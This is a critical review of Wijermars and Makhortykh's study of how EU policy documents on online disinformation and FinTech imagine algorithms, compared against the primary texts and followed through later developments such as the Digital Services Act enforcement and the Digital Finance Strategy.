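# Wijermars and Makhortykh on how EU policy imagines algorithms in the fight against disinformation and in finance

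## What did Wijermars and Makhortykh study, and how?

Social media and finance both rely on algorithms. On a platform such as Facebook, a recommender system (an algorithm that decides which content a user sees, and in what order) fills the feed, while other programs search for posts to remove. In finance, algorithms score applicants for credit, flag suspicious payments and place orders on exchanges. The European Union makes policy on both areas. In 2018 its executive, the European Commission, published an action plan for FinTech (technology-enabled innovation in financial services) and another against disinformation, which the EU defines as verifiably false or misleading information that people spread for profit or to deceive, and that may cause public harm.

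Wijermars and Makhortykh (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of algorithmic governance in EU policy on online disinformation*, compared these two plans and seven related documents. They asked what EU institutions expected algorithms to do in each field, and what future those institutions had in mind. They found that policymakers working on disinformation hoped to restore an unmanipulated public sphere, while those working on finance hoped to build a competitive single market.

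Mariëlle Wijermars is an associate professor who studies internet governance and how authoritarian states such as Russia restrict information, according to Maastricht University's staff page, *Dr Mariëlle Wijermars (M.W.)*. Mykola Makhortykh is a lecturer who studies search engines, recommender systems and the effect of AI on Holocaust memory, according to the University of Bern's staff page, *Dr. Mykola Makhortykh*.

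Their article appeared in a special issue of *New Media & Society* on algorithmic governance in context, which Wijermars edited with three colleagues. Gritsenko, Markham and colleagues (2022) introduced the issue's eight papers in *Algorithms, contexts, governance*, where they assume that people's beliefs about algorithms matter as much as what the algorithms technically do. If that is right, policy documents are worth reading even where they describe the technology badly, since officials can misunderstand an algorithm and still fund it, require it or ban it.

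### The sociotechnical imaginary

The concept in the article's title, the sociotechnical imaginary, comes from research on science and technology in society. It means a shared, institutionally backed vision of a future society and the technology meant to bring it about. Jasanoff and Kim introduced the term in *Containing the Atom* (2009) to explain why the United States and South Korea had treated nuclear power so differently. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could get out of control and had to be contained. South Korea's leaders saw nuclear power as "atoms for development" and built it into the country's scientific and political practice. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions shaped the two countries' very different responses to shocks such as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

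A policy agenda sets out what a government means to do. An imaginary is the picture of a good future that makes some items on the agenda look obvious and keeps others off it. It is also part of laws, budgets and relations of power, where it can be present without anyone announcing it. Jasanoff and Kim's material includes examples from South Korea. In 1972 President Park Chung Hee issued an authoritarian constitution with a new article on promoting science and technology for the sake of the national economy. In 1975 the country capped nuclear liability at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. The government had raised the cap to 50 billion won by 2001, still far below the American total of $10 billion.

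Wijermars and Makhortykh note that visions backed by powerful institutions gain prominence while others stay marginal, which is a reason to look at what the EU's own institutions imagine.

### Algorithmic governance and its spiral

Algorithmic governance is the use of digital technologies, especially AI and big data, to order social life, together with the rules placed on such systems. Researchers usually split it in two. Governance by algorithms means using them as a means of regulation, as when a platform moderates content automatically or a police force predicts where crime will happen. Governance of algorithms means regulating the systems themselves, for instance by making them transparent enough for someone to hold their operators to account. (This is harder than it sounds, because details that help an auditor can also help an attacker.)

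Wijermars and Makhortykh find the split useful for organising a discussion but otherwise misleading, so they don't use it in their analysis. Suppose a platform installs a program that removes false posts. The program makes more mistakes than any team of people could review, so someone installs a second program to monitor it, and that one needs monitoring too. Wijermars and Makhortykh call this a "spiral of regulation", in which each mechanism of control creates a need for others to control it. On this view, anyone who governs by algorithms soon has to govern algorithms, and will probably use algorithms to do so. They also avoid the split because, in practice, policy documents often treat both sides together.

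Wijermars and Makhortykh take the phrase from *Regulatory Takings*, a 2001 book by Steven Eagle, a law professor who, judging by Eagle's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015), writes mostly about property and land use. It therefore offers an analogy from American property law but no evidence about algorithms. Wijermars and Makhortykh assert the spiral more than they demonstrate it. A court or a human auditor can check an algorithm without building another one. Still, the argument is somewhat convincing where there is too much for humans to review, and finance already has a market in RegTech, technology used to comply with regulation or to supervise compliance.

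Campbell-Verduyn and Lenglet (2025), in *Beyond the hype*, cite the study for the idea of a feedback loop in which algorithms are seen as both problem and solution, so technology is used to justify more technology. They see something similar in RegTech, where they think automation has become an end in itself. But they argue mainly from industry papers and earlier scholarship, so they extend the idea more than they test it.

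Refusing the split also makes the results harder to interpret. An official who hopes that an algorithm will catch money launderers and an official who wants limits on credit-scoring algorithms are both talking about algorithmic governance, but their attitudes to it are quite different. The reader has to keep checking which attitude is meant.

How much an algorithm decides on its own matters as well. For this the authors turn to Campbell-Verduyn, Goguen and Porter, in *Big Data and algorithmic governance*, a 2017 study of credit scoring, of the Basel III rules for banks and of high-frequency trading. That study distinguished governance through, with and by algorithms, and Wijermars and Makhortykh attach a financial example to each:

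- **Through algorithms:** the algorithm informs an expert who makes the final decision, as when a loan officer consults a credit score.
- **With algorithms:** the algorithm's output carries more weight, as in measuring whether a bank holds enough capital.
- **By algorithms:** the algorithm makes decisions and carries them out largely alone, as when a trading program places buy and sell orders.

("By" has a narrower meaning here than in the pair "by" and "of", where it covers any use of algorithms to regulate.) The levels describe uses of a technology, so one system can move between them. A credit score is advice when a loan officer reads it, but it becomes closer to a decision when the lender lets the software reject applicants without human review. Likewise, a social media program may flag a post for a moderator or delete it outright. Sorting the nine documents this way would have been interesting,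 but Wijermars and Makhortykh use the framework as background and organise their analysis differently.

### Why disinformation and FinTech?

Most research on algorithmic governance covers only one field, such as news or law enforcement. That makes it hard to tell which problems are inherent to algorithms and which are specific to a particular setting. Wijermars and Makhortykh therefore compared two fields, the fight against disinformation and finance, and they give several reasons for choosing them.

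Algorithms are widespread in both finance and the fight against disinformation, and they can affect citizens' rights. A moderation system may misclassify a true post as false and remove it. A financial firm may treat a prediction about a customer as more reliable than it is. Both fields also cross borders, so national authorities have to cooperate by setting up channels for exchanging data, aligning the models that detect threats and perhaps auditing algorithms across states. In both fields, algorithms can contribute to the problem, form part of the regulatory response and help check compliance.

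The growth of Big Tech also means that regulators in both fields are struggling with the same kind of company, and sometimes with the same company. Large platforms already shape what people read, and some technology companies, known in the literature as TechFins, have used their customer data to move into finance. Wijermars and Makhortykh's main examples are the Chinese companies Tencent and Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay.

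The last reason, the overlap in companies, seems the most persuasive because a gap in one field's rules can matter in the other. The other reasons are less specific to these two fields, since pervasive algorithms and risks to rights would also justify a study of policing or welfare, and online retail crosses borders just as readily.

### Nine documents and three questions

The authors started from the two action plans of 2018 and traced related EU policy backward and forward in time. They picked documents by hand, because officials often refer to algorithms by other names and a keyword search would have missed them. They also left out bodies such as the European Central Bank and the Council of Europe. Had they included them, a difference between the two fields might have come from the type of institution behind a document. This is the corpus they ended up with:

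| Field | Document | Institution | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Resolution on online platforms and the digital single market | Parliament | 2017 |
| Disinformation | Communication "Tackling online disinformation" | Commission | 2018 |
| Disinformation | Code of Practice on Disinformation | Commission (as listed) | 2018 |
| Disinformation | Action Plan against Disinformation | Commission | 2018 |
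| Disinformation | Progress report on the April communication | Commission | 2018 |
| Disinformation | Communication on COVID-19 disinformation | Commission | 2020 |
| FinTech | Resolution on FinTech | Parliament | 2017 |
| FinTech | Consultation document on FinTech | Commission | 2017 |
| FinTech | FinTech Action Plan | Commission | 2018 |

Wijermars and Makhortykh asked three questions about each field's documents. What problem or opportunity do the documents describe, and how do algorithms affect it? What do they propose to do, and does the proposal involve algorithms? What outcome do they set as a goal, and what place do algorithms have in it?

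The question about outcomes contains a value judgment. Before presenting any results, Wijermars and Makhortykh argue that policy works better when it includes a vision of how algorithms should ideally function, because that vision guides later decisions and gives people a standard for assessing them. Without one, they think, policymakers end up only trying to limit damage. This is plausible, but it's a premise of the study that the nine documents could not confirm. Someone who thinks governments should stop specific harms and leave the future of public debate alone would see the lack of a vision as restraint.

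Wijermars and Makhortykh studied documents rather than interviewing officials because they see an imaginary as belonging to an institution. Interviews would bring out what individual officials think, while a published policy has gone through formal procedures and records what the institution was collectively willing to endorse. That's a good reason to start with documents, but a weaker reason to use nothing else, since an imaginary is also supposed to show in budgets and relations of power. Jasanoff and Kim drew on Supreme Court cases, liability law and presidential speeches over several decades. Nine policy texts from about three years can support claims about how EU institutions wrote about algorithms, but much less about what they paid for or enforced. Wijermars and Makhortykh suggest that future studies add interviews with policymakers and research on lobbying.

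The choice of documents raises further problems. Six concern disinformation and only three concern FinTech. This imbalance weakens the study less than one might expect, because Wijermars and Makhortykh conclude that the disinformation documents lack a defined future, and six documents offer more chances to find one than three do.

The mix of document types is more worrying. Each field has one parliamentary resolution and one action plan, and these match reasonably well (although the resolution on the disinformation side is about online platforms in general), but the other documents do not. Officials have less reason to describe the society of the future in a progress report or an emergency communication during a pandemic than when they ask an industry how to make European finance more competitive. Some of the contrast between the two fields may therefore come from the types of document compared.

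Timing could have a similar effect. The FinTech set ends with the action plan of March 2018, while the disinformation set runs into 2020, so any change in the EU's general thinking about digital policy in those two years could show up in the disinformation set alone.

The corpus also doesn't fully match the stated scope. Wijermars and Makhortykh write that they covered the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. But their table lists seven documents from the Commission, two from the Parliament and none from the Council. They don't explain the absence of Council documents, which leaves the corpus without the member states' own view of either field.

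They also list the Code of Practice on Disinformation as a Commission document. But they correctly describe it elsewhere as self-regulation by companies including Google, Facebook and Mozilla, and they say in their conclusion that they left industry frameworks out. They excluded the European Central Bank to avoid confusing the comparison by mixing types of institution, but including a text made up of companies' commitments confuses it at least as much. The Code also supplies a good part of their evidence on what outcome the disinformation documents aim at, so some of what they present as the EU's vision may be the platforms' own.

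Wijermars and Makhortykh publish no coding scheme (a set of rules for what counts as, say, a vision of the future), and they report no check on whether two readers would classify the same passage alike. Plenty of interpretive research does without these, but this study depends heavily on inference because the disinformation documents seldom mention algorithms directly. For instance, when the Commission asks platforms to give priority to authoritative sources, Wijermars and Makhortykh count this as an algorithm-based solution, reasoning that no platform could do it at scale any other way. They are probably right, but another reader might classify such passages differently, and without published rules the only way to check their reading is to go back to the documents.

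## What do the EU's disinformation documents expect algorithms to do?

Between 2017 and 2020, EU institutions changed how they described disinformation and whom they blamed for it. Wijermars and Makhortykh start with the Parliament's 2017 resolution, in which members called for a stronger response to "fake news" without discussing who was using it. By December 2018 the Commission was writing about foreign states and information warfare. In 2020, during the pandemic, it described an "infodemic", blamed domestic as well as foreign actors, and named Russia and China as especially heavy users of disinformation.

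According to Wijermars and Makhortykh, the EU's documents mostly leave the role of algorithms in disinformation unspecified. They found mentions of bots and of Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' personal data, but little on how platforms' own systems help spread falsehoods.

The proposed solutions depend on algorithms that the documents don't describe. Companies that signed the Code of Practice promised tools for checking where advertisements appear, and technology to help people judge doubtful news. In the Action Plan, the Commission asked for data-mining software and a rapid alert system that would let member states warn each other of disinformation campaigns in real time. In 2020 it asked platforms to promote authoritative sources and to tell users when they had interacted with disinformation.

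Wijermars and Makhortykh had to infer the desired outcome from the documents' priorities, such as access to authentic information and trust in public institutions. They conclude that algorithms are meant to help restore an unmanipulated public sphere in which citizens rely on authoritative sources. They call this a "presupposed status quo". "Presupposed" is fair, since Europe had propaganda and partisan newspapers long before it had recommender systems.

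### Why would a missing vision matter?

Wijermars and Makhortykh assume that policy needs a vision of the future, and they expect the lack of one to do practical harm, partly because it leaves few benchmarks. If a platform reports deleting a million accounts, but nobody has decided what healthy public debate looks like, it's hard to say whether a million was too few or too many.

Wijermars and Makhortykh also think that aiming only to get rid of false content encourages technosolutionism, which means treating a social or political problem as one technology can fix. A better filter then looks like the obvious answer, and slower work, such as building a healthy range of news media, gets less attention.

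Wijermars and Makhortykh worry most about censorship in member states where democracy is weak or weakening. If a government spreads falsehoods itself, platforms that rank national authorities above other sources will promote its claims. If officials decide what counts as disinformation, automated detection may hide criticism of them. Wijermars and Makhortykh give no case of this happening, but the risk is plausible because the Commission asked platforms in 2020 to prioritise information from national authorities.

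### The Communication of April 2018

The clearest evidence against the study is in one of the documents it analyses, the European Commission's *Tackling online disinformation* (2018). The Commission listed the mechanisms that spread disinformation online and labelled one of them "Algorithm-based". It explained that platforms make money from attention, and that personalised and sensational content attracts the most attention, so ranking algorithms favour it. It added that the algorithms also "indirectly heighten polarisation" by making it easier for like-minded people to share such content.

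The Commission then described a similar problem in advertising, where websites that publish sensational falsehoods can earn money because advertisers often pay by the click and automated networks place their advertisements in real time. It listed bots and fake accounts last.

This is a causal account of what algorithms do, and it puts much of the blame on the platforms' business model. It's hard to reconcile with the claim that the documents leave the role of algorithms largely unspecified. Wijermars and Makhortykh cite the Communication only twice in their findings, both times on the harm disinformation does, and don't discuss this passage.

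As remedies, the Commission wanted platforms to provide detailed information on how their ranking algorithms behave and to develop ways to test them. It also wanted fact-checkers and academics to have access to platform data. It planned to assess the Code of Practice with key performance indicators and kept open the option of regulation if the results were poor.

Those indicators appeared in December, in the European Commission's *Implementation of the Communication "Tackling online disinformation"* (2018). This progress report is also in the corpus, but Wijermars and Makhortykh don't cite it in their findings. It has a table of the information the Commission planned to collect on each of the Code's 15 commitments. These are four of them:

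| Commitment | Information the Commission planned to collect |
|---|---|
| Make advertisements distinguishable from editorial content | Share of political advertisements with proper labels; number taken down for breaking transparency rules |
| Set policies on identity and the misuse of bots | Number of fake accounts identified and disabled; number of posts acted against |
| Invest in ways to prioritise authoritative information in search and feeds | Progress on the commitment; work with media organisations and fact-checkers |
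| Help people find diverse perspectives | Investment in tools; their availability and use |

There were more indicators than the study suggests. But in the row on authoritative information, the one most directly about ranking algorithms, the Commission asked for little more than progress reports. It could count advertisements and accounts, but it admitted that some aims, such as empowering consumers, can't always be quantified. It also set no target values, so even a complete set of figures wouldn't have shown whether a platform had done enough.

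A narrower version of the complaint about benchmarks is therefore right. The Commission could measure what platforms did, but it had no comparable way to measure whether public debate was improving.

The Communication mostly supports Wijermars and Makhortykh on technosolutionism. The European Commission wrote that AI, under human oversight, would be "crucial" for verifying, identifying and tagging disinformation. It hoped that blockchain would help preserve the integrity of content and that "cognitive algorithms" would make search results more reliable. It didn't explain how a program would handle the hard part, distinguishing a false claim from a disputed one.

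Some of the spending points the same way. According to the progress report, the European Commission selected four new projects in 2018 to develop verification technology and similar tools, at a cost of about €10 million. Its call for data-driven news about EU affairs was worth about €1.9 million. (This is a rough comparison, because the Commission also supported journalism through other programmes.)

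But the Commission also warned against expecting any single solution. It traced disinformation partly to economic insecurity and rising extremism, and it noted that news publishers had lost a net €9.47 billion in revenue between 2010 and 2014. It proposed more media literacy teaching, encouraged member states to consider subsidies for quality journalism, and asked for safeguards against the censorship of satire and dissent. Its documents therefore included the goal of a healthy media environment, which Wijermars and Makhortykh share.

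The Communication even begins to describe a future in which platforms explain their rankings, researchers can check them and newspapers get a larger share of the revenue. That would be different from Europe before Facebook. But the Communication doesn't state what a recommender system should aim for instead of attention, and the criticism seems right on that point.

### The Action Plan and its auditors

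The *Action Plan against Disinformation*, which the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief issued in December 2018, fits the study much better. The word "algorithm" never appears in it. The Commission still linked the scale of the problem to platforms' ability to amplify and target messages, but now attributed those messages to "malicious actors". It cited an EU analysis unit's assessment that Russian disinformation posed the greatest threat to the Union.

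The remedies changed accordingly. The Commission expected the strategic communication budget to rise from €1.9 million to €5 million in 2019 and planned to add 50 to 55 staff over two years, along with data mining experts. It wanted the alert system because the first hours after a falsehood appears are critical for responding to it.

One of the plan's stated aims is a democratic debate "free from manipulation", which is close to the status quo that Wijermars and Makhortykh describe. The plan also has a long-term objective of making the Union more resilient against disinformation through education, journalism and fact-checking, which goes further towards describing a future than they acknowledge. But resilience is the ability to withstand a threat, so this objective doesn't describe what public debate should be like once the threat has gone.

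In *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent external auditor, examined the plan's first two years, up to September 2020, and judged the plan relevant but incomplete. Some objectives used words such as "strengthen", which could not be measured. The plan had no overall performance indicators, five of its ten actions had no indicators of their own, and the Commission had not arranged to evaluate the plan as a whole. Only one of the 102 indicators in the 2019 management plan of the Commission's communication department concerned disinformation, and it measured the number of meetings.

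This strongly supports the complaint about benchmarks, and it comes from people who were checking whether a plan worked and had no reason to defend a theory of imaginaries.

The alert system started on schedule in March 2019 but had issued no alerts by the time of the audit. An alert required a campaign with "transnational significant impact", which nobody could quantify. About a third of the member states accounted for most of the activity. But national officials valued the system as a place to exchange information, and the team that ran it saw building a community as its main purpose.

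Perhaps there was little cause for alarm in 2019, since the Commission found no large-scale covert interference in that year's European elections. That explanation works less well for 2020, when the Commission described an unprecedented wave of false information.

The European Court of Auditors also concluded that the Code of Practice had failed to hold platforms accountable. Google reported that it had blocked or removed over 82.5 million advertisements related to COVID-19 in the first eight months of 2020, but the auditors pointed out that such figures are of limited use without a baseline or a way for the Commission to verify them. Platforms also used different formats and terms, so their reports were hard to compare.

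The auditors also found no EU media literacy strategy that covered disinformation, only scattered actions. The audit therefore supports the claim that EU policy neglected alternatives to technology more strongly than the text of the Communication does.

### AI as threat and remedy

*Socio-Technical Imaginaries of AI's Role in the Strengthened EU Code of Practice* (Flores Moleón, 2025) later reached a similar conclusion about technosolutionism from a partly different set of texts: the April 2018 Communication, the revised Code of 2022, and 2023 reports by Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok on their work. Flores Moleón classified each text by criteria including the function it gave to AI and how much it left to automation.

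Throughout the documents, AI is described both as a means of spreading disinformation, for instance through deepfakes, and as necessary for detecting, labelling and moderating it. Flores Moleón calls the result a "technological dependency cycle", in which institutions invest more in automated defences as they see more danger, and treat the shortcomings of those defences as a reason to improve them. This resembles the spiral of regulation, but Flores Moleón derives the cycle from the documents.

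The finding supports the charge of technosolutionism and weakens the claim about silence, because Flores Moleón found both roles in the April Communication. But Flores Moleón located passages by searching for references to AI and automation, so AI was bound to look central in them. Flores Moleón classified all the texts as "dual", so the classification can't separate a company that mainly fears AI from one that mainly relies on it. Flores Moleón also misquotes the Commission's "tagging" as "tracking", and then lists tracking among the functions that the Commission gave to AI. The study covers what institutions and companies wrote, so it can't show how well the automated systems worked.

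### Did later law supply the missing benchmarks?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) was still a proposal when Wijermars and Makhortykh wrote their paper. They suggested that future research examine whether it overcame the limitations they had found. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes the DSA's duties as a pyramid, with basic rules for all intermediary services and the strictest rules for very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

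Each year, these companies must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and civic discourse, and take measures to reduce them. The duty covers disinformation linked to recommender systems, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. An outside auditor then checks each company's compliance, also once a year. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) describes this as two circles of auditing, one internal and one external.

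The DSA also gives outsiders more information about platforms. Approved researchers can request data that platforms don't publish, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Platforms have to report how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. They also have to submit their reasons for individual moderation decisions to a public database.

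Users can challenge a decision to remove or demote their posts, and the platform can't rely entirely on automation to resolve the complaint. If they are still unhappy, they can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding. This partly addresses the worry about censorship. But while a journalist can complain if a platform demotes an article for breaking its rules, they can't if the article ranks lower because the platform is promoting government sources above it, since there is no decision against them to appeal.

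The voluntary Code also gained some legal weight on 1 July 2025, when it became a Code of Conduct under the DSA. Flores Moleón describes it as a key benchmark for judging whether very large platforms comply. Auditors now have to check signatories' commitments. But companies can still decline to sign, and X had already withdrawn from the earlier Code.

This has certainly produced more information, but it is less clear that it has produced benchmarks. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) counts over 58 million moderation actions that Instagram reported across three reporting periods starting in September 2023, but this count again measures only activity. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) covers risk assessments that eight platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025, and notes that regulators had given no guidance on the method. Apart from Facebook and Instagram, which both belong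 to Meta, each platform reported risk in its own way. The Court of Auditors had made much the same complaint about reports under the old Code.

The Commission's guidelines on reducing risks to elections give platforms some direction. The DSA also requires them to look for negative effects on civic discourse, which is more than the Action Plan did. But it doesn't define good civic discourse, so the benchmark that Wijermars and Makhortykh wanted most is still missing.

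The Digital Services Act (DSA) has done more for accountability. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X's violations included a paid "blue checkmark" that misled users and an advertising database that was unreliable and hard to search. The Commission had asked platforms for such databases in April 2018, when they could refuse without penalty. Enforcement was slow, though. According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission had opened proceedings almost two years before the fine.

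Larger penalties followed outside the field of disinformation. In July 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform AliExpress €550 million over unsafe or illegal products, as Chávarri (2026) reported in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*. Cases closer to disinformation are at an earlier stage. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers proper access to public data. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced another preliminary finding against TikTok, about its "For You" feed, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). That feed is a recommender system, so a final decision could show how far the DSA regulates ranking itself.

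The clearest test of the risk assessments so far is about fraud. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission said that Meta hadn't properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures to promote investments. The risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments, which suggests that a company can file the required reports for years without fixing the problem. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

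Scam advertisements fall outside the EU's definition of disinformation, which excludes misleading advertising. But they work in a similar way and cause financial damage. The Commission suggested, among other things, that Meta exchange warnings about suspicious content with banks.

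## What do the EU's FinTech documents expect algorithms to do?

EU officials who wrote about FinTech were more hopeful about algorithms than those who wrote about disinformation. Wijermars and Makhortykh find that the FinTech officials saw the main problem as barriers to adopting new technology in finance, and paid less attention to the harm it might do once adopted.

The clearest example is the European Commission's *FinTech Action plan* (2018). A financial firm licensed in one member state can often use that licence as a "passport" to serve customers in all the others. But national supervisors applied the licensing rules differently, and some new services had no EU-wide licence. Eleven countries had written their own, often conflicting, rules for crowdfunding. Firms also told the Commission that some laws favoured paper documents or required customers to be physically present, which is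 a problem for banks that operate only through an app.

The Commission saw only a limited case for broad new legislation, because respondents to its consultation thought most new business models could work under existing EU rules. It therefore favoured mostly light remedies, such as the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a new service for a limited time with a supervisor's support. The firm must still follow EU law, but the supervisor can use any discretion the rules allow.

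Parliament had supported sandboxes in 2017 for services "with potential benefits for society", a condition the Commission left out. *FinTech Action Plan* (2019), from the German think tank cep, objected that supervisors would choose which firms got special treatment, and that unfinished rules could expose consumers to more risk. It preferred innovation hubs, where any firm can ask how the existing rules apply to it.

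The Commission's plan presents algorithms mainly as tools. The Commission hoped that RegTech would automate reporting and improve supervision. It also wanted online calculators, comparison sites and automated advisers to help ordinary people choose investments. The word "algorithms" appears only once, in the passage on these tools, so the Commission wrote almost as little about algorithms here as in its plan against disinformation.

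The Commission wanted "a thriving and globally competitive European financial sector", in which technology would make existing markets more efficient, create new ones and connect those still separated by national borders. For example, a saver in Portugal could compare funds from across the Union, and a small firm in Estonia could borrow from investors in Spain.

This is a real vision of the future, as Wijermars and Makhortykh argue, but it has its own problem with benchmarks. The annex to the European Commission's *FinTech Action Plan* (2018) gives dates for nearly all of the plan's 19 initiatives but provides no way to tell whether finance has become more competitive, cheaper or easier to get.

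### How did the concerns narrow?

Wijermars and Makhortykh also show that EU institutions had earlier worried about more than obstacles. They compare the Action Plan with two texts: the European Parliament's *FinTech* (2017), a resolution asking the Commission to draw up such a plan, and the European Commission's *FinTech* (2017), a consultation of companies and the public.

| Concern | Parliament's resolution (2017) | Consultation (2017) | Action Plan (2018) |
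|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or biased algorithms | Could exclude consumers and cause systemic risk | Asks whether algorithms need initial and ongoing review | Wants "appropriate algorithms" for investment tools |
| Unfair pricing and exclusion | Warns of discriminatory data use and dynamic pricing | Warns that insurers could price out high-risk customers | No mention |
| Jobs | Wants retraining at the heart of any strategy | Expects some jobs to go and others to appear | No mention |
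| Explaining automated decisions | Recalls a right to an explanation | Asks about the transparency of algorithms | Relies on data protection law in general |
| Responsibility for losses | Asks the Commission to address the difficulty of tracing it | Notes that the liable party may be hard to identify | Raises liability only for blockchain; firms stay responsible for their own compliance |
| Large technology companies | Names "tech giants" and warns about network effects | Notes that big data holders may refuse to share | Mentions dependence on a few cloud providers |

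The Action Plan is clearly the narrowest of the three documents, but they don't quite show a steady narrowing over time. The consultation opened in March 2017, before Parliament adopted its resolution in May, so Commission officials couldn't have been weakening an adopted text, although they did know of the draft.

Wijermars and Makhortykh also claim that the consultation treats consumer safety as a financial risk and not as a possible harm to society, which is partly right but too strong. The officials did worry about financial risks, for example that automated advisers using similar customer profiles would encourage investors to move in herds. But they also discussed harms that are social in the ordinary sense. If insurers used sensors to track how people drive, careful drivers might pay less, while others could lose cover they had always been able to afford. The officials added that such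 technology reduces people's privacy, and they asked for examples of companies using big data to charge customers different prices.

The sharper change came with the Action Plan. Some of it probably reflects the type of document, since including a worry in a plan commits someone to act on it. But that doesn't fully explain the change, because the Commission had asked directly whether AI in finance needed more oversight, and the plan contains no answer.

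Other institutions noticed some of the gaps. In July 2018 the European Economic and Social Committee (2018), a body that advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, warned that FinTech was eliminating a significant number of jobs and asked member states to help the workers affected. It supported the plan overall, by 126 votes to 1. It didn't mention biased algorithms either.

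### The missing TechFins

The Commission's plan also doesn't mention TechFins, technology companies moving into finance. Wijermars and Makhortykh describe a FinTech as a financial intermediary and a TechFin as a data intermediary. An online marketplace, for example, knows what its customers buy, so it may judge their ability to repay a loan better than a bank can. But the much stricter financial rules apply only once it has direct access to clients' money, and by then it may already have much influence over who gets credit.

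Wijermars and Makhortykh think that the plan could strengthen large platforms, although it was meant to increase competition. The Commission wanted common technical standards so that outside companies could connect to customers' bank accounts, as EU payments law already required banks to allow. A start-up benefits from this, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users benefits more, because it can combine the payment data with the other data it holds on them. Each new user also makes the platform more attractive to sellers, who attract more users. Banks had to open their accounts, but the plan had no similar requirement for the data that platforms hold.

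This argument is reasonable, and Parliament made part of it in 2017 when it warned that network effects leave many digital markets with only a few companies. But it's a prediction, and Wijermars and Makhortykh provide no data on market shares to test it. Easier access to accounts also lowers a barrier that had protected large banks, so competition could increase or decrease overall.

### Is "beyond scope" fair?

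Wijermars and Makhortykh conclude that the consumer side of FinTech is "conveniently placed 'beyond scope'". The Commission did not use the words "beyond scope" about consumers, though the inner quotation marks might suggest it did. It promised "high levels of investor and consumer protection" and wanted new services to spread without compromising that protection. It also proposed a crowdfunding law, partly to protect investors.

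The plan's focus on consumers grew while officials were writing it. In the introduction to a draft, the *FinTech Action plan* (2017), the European Commission named cyber risks as the main challenge and promised that potential risks would be "adequately monitored and mitigated". The final introduction adds data protection, consumer and investor protection, and market integrity to the challenges. The final plan also has a section on helping people choose investments, while the draft's table of contents lists nothing similar.

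The final plan also makes clear that a bank can pay another company to check its customers' identities but remains responsible for meeting anti-money-laundering rules. Parliament had asked for this principle in 2017, so at least one of its concerns made it into the plan. The principle only establishes who answers to the supervisor, not how a customer whom the software wrongly flags can challenge the result.

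The criticism is strongest on investment tools. The Commission asked for appropriate algorithms and for results "presented in a fair and easy to understand way", but didn't explain what would make an algorithm appropriate. A comparison site could meet the second demand with a clear ranking that favours whoever pays it most. Existing law was better than this passage suggests, because EU investment rules already made firms responsible for checking that automated advice suited the customer. But those rules cover personal recommendations, which a calculator or comparison site may not make.

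None of the 19 initiatives is mainly about protecting consumers or checking algorithms, and the investment tools don't appear in the annex. The Commission planned no work on consumers who are subject to automated decisions, so "beyond scope" is a fair description of how it treated them. The phrase is unfair to the plan as a whole, in which consumer protection limits what firms may do.

### Did the consumer come back?

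Wijermars and Makhortykh ended their FinTech corpus in 2018, so it leaves out the Digital Finance Strategy that the Commission published in September 2020, more than a year before their study came out. In the strategy, the Commission still wanted a single market for digital finance, rules that suited innovation and more data sharing. But it made addressing the risks of digital finance a separate priority, promised to apply the same rules to the same activity and the same risk, and discussed technology companies directly.

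The omission of TechFins was therefore partly out of date when the study appeared. In a payments strategy published the same day, the Commission warned that large technology companies could use their customer data and their power in search or social media to enter the payments market. In 2021 it told the EU's financial supervisors that such companies might pose systemic risks.

In *The platformisation of digital payments*, Ferrari (2022) coded 41 documents on FinTech and payments from six EU bodies, mostly issued between 2017 and 2021, and found two pictures of the consumer. One is an empowered shopper who wants fast, personalised services and gets them through competition. The other is a vulnerable user whom companies can manipulate with the data they collect. The first picture dominates, and Ferrari argues that it helps to justify opening up the payments market.

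Even when officials recognised that users could be vulnerable, they often proposed educating them. In 2017, for instance, the European Banking Authority warned that firms could use personal data to encourage frivolous spending, and recommended making consumers more aware of the risk. This puts much of the burden on the consumers the firms are trying to influence.

Ferrari contrasts this with the Commission's consumer policy. In its 2020 New Consumer Agenda, the Commission acknowledged that companies can use data and cognitive biases to push people into decisions against their own interests. The Commission thus saw consumers quite differently in different policy fields, which is good evidence that the vision behind a policy affects whose interests officials notice.

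Ferrari also suggests that industry shaped this vision. According to the Commission's 2021 summary, its consultation on digital finance received 5 responses from citizens and 125 from industry. But Ferrari acknowledges not having traced any particular idea from a company to a policy document.

Ferrari's study supports Wijermars and Makhortykh, but it isn't fully independent of theirs because both cover Parliament's resolution and the Action Plan. Ferrari also left out the main payments law and looked at how officials discussed consumers. The law might still protect consumers better than the policy papers do, and for credit it now does.

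### Who answers for an automated decision?

Much of that protection comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed in some cases, for instance when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually ask for a human to step in and contest the decision.

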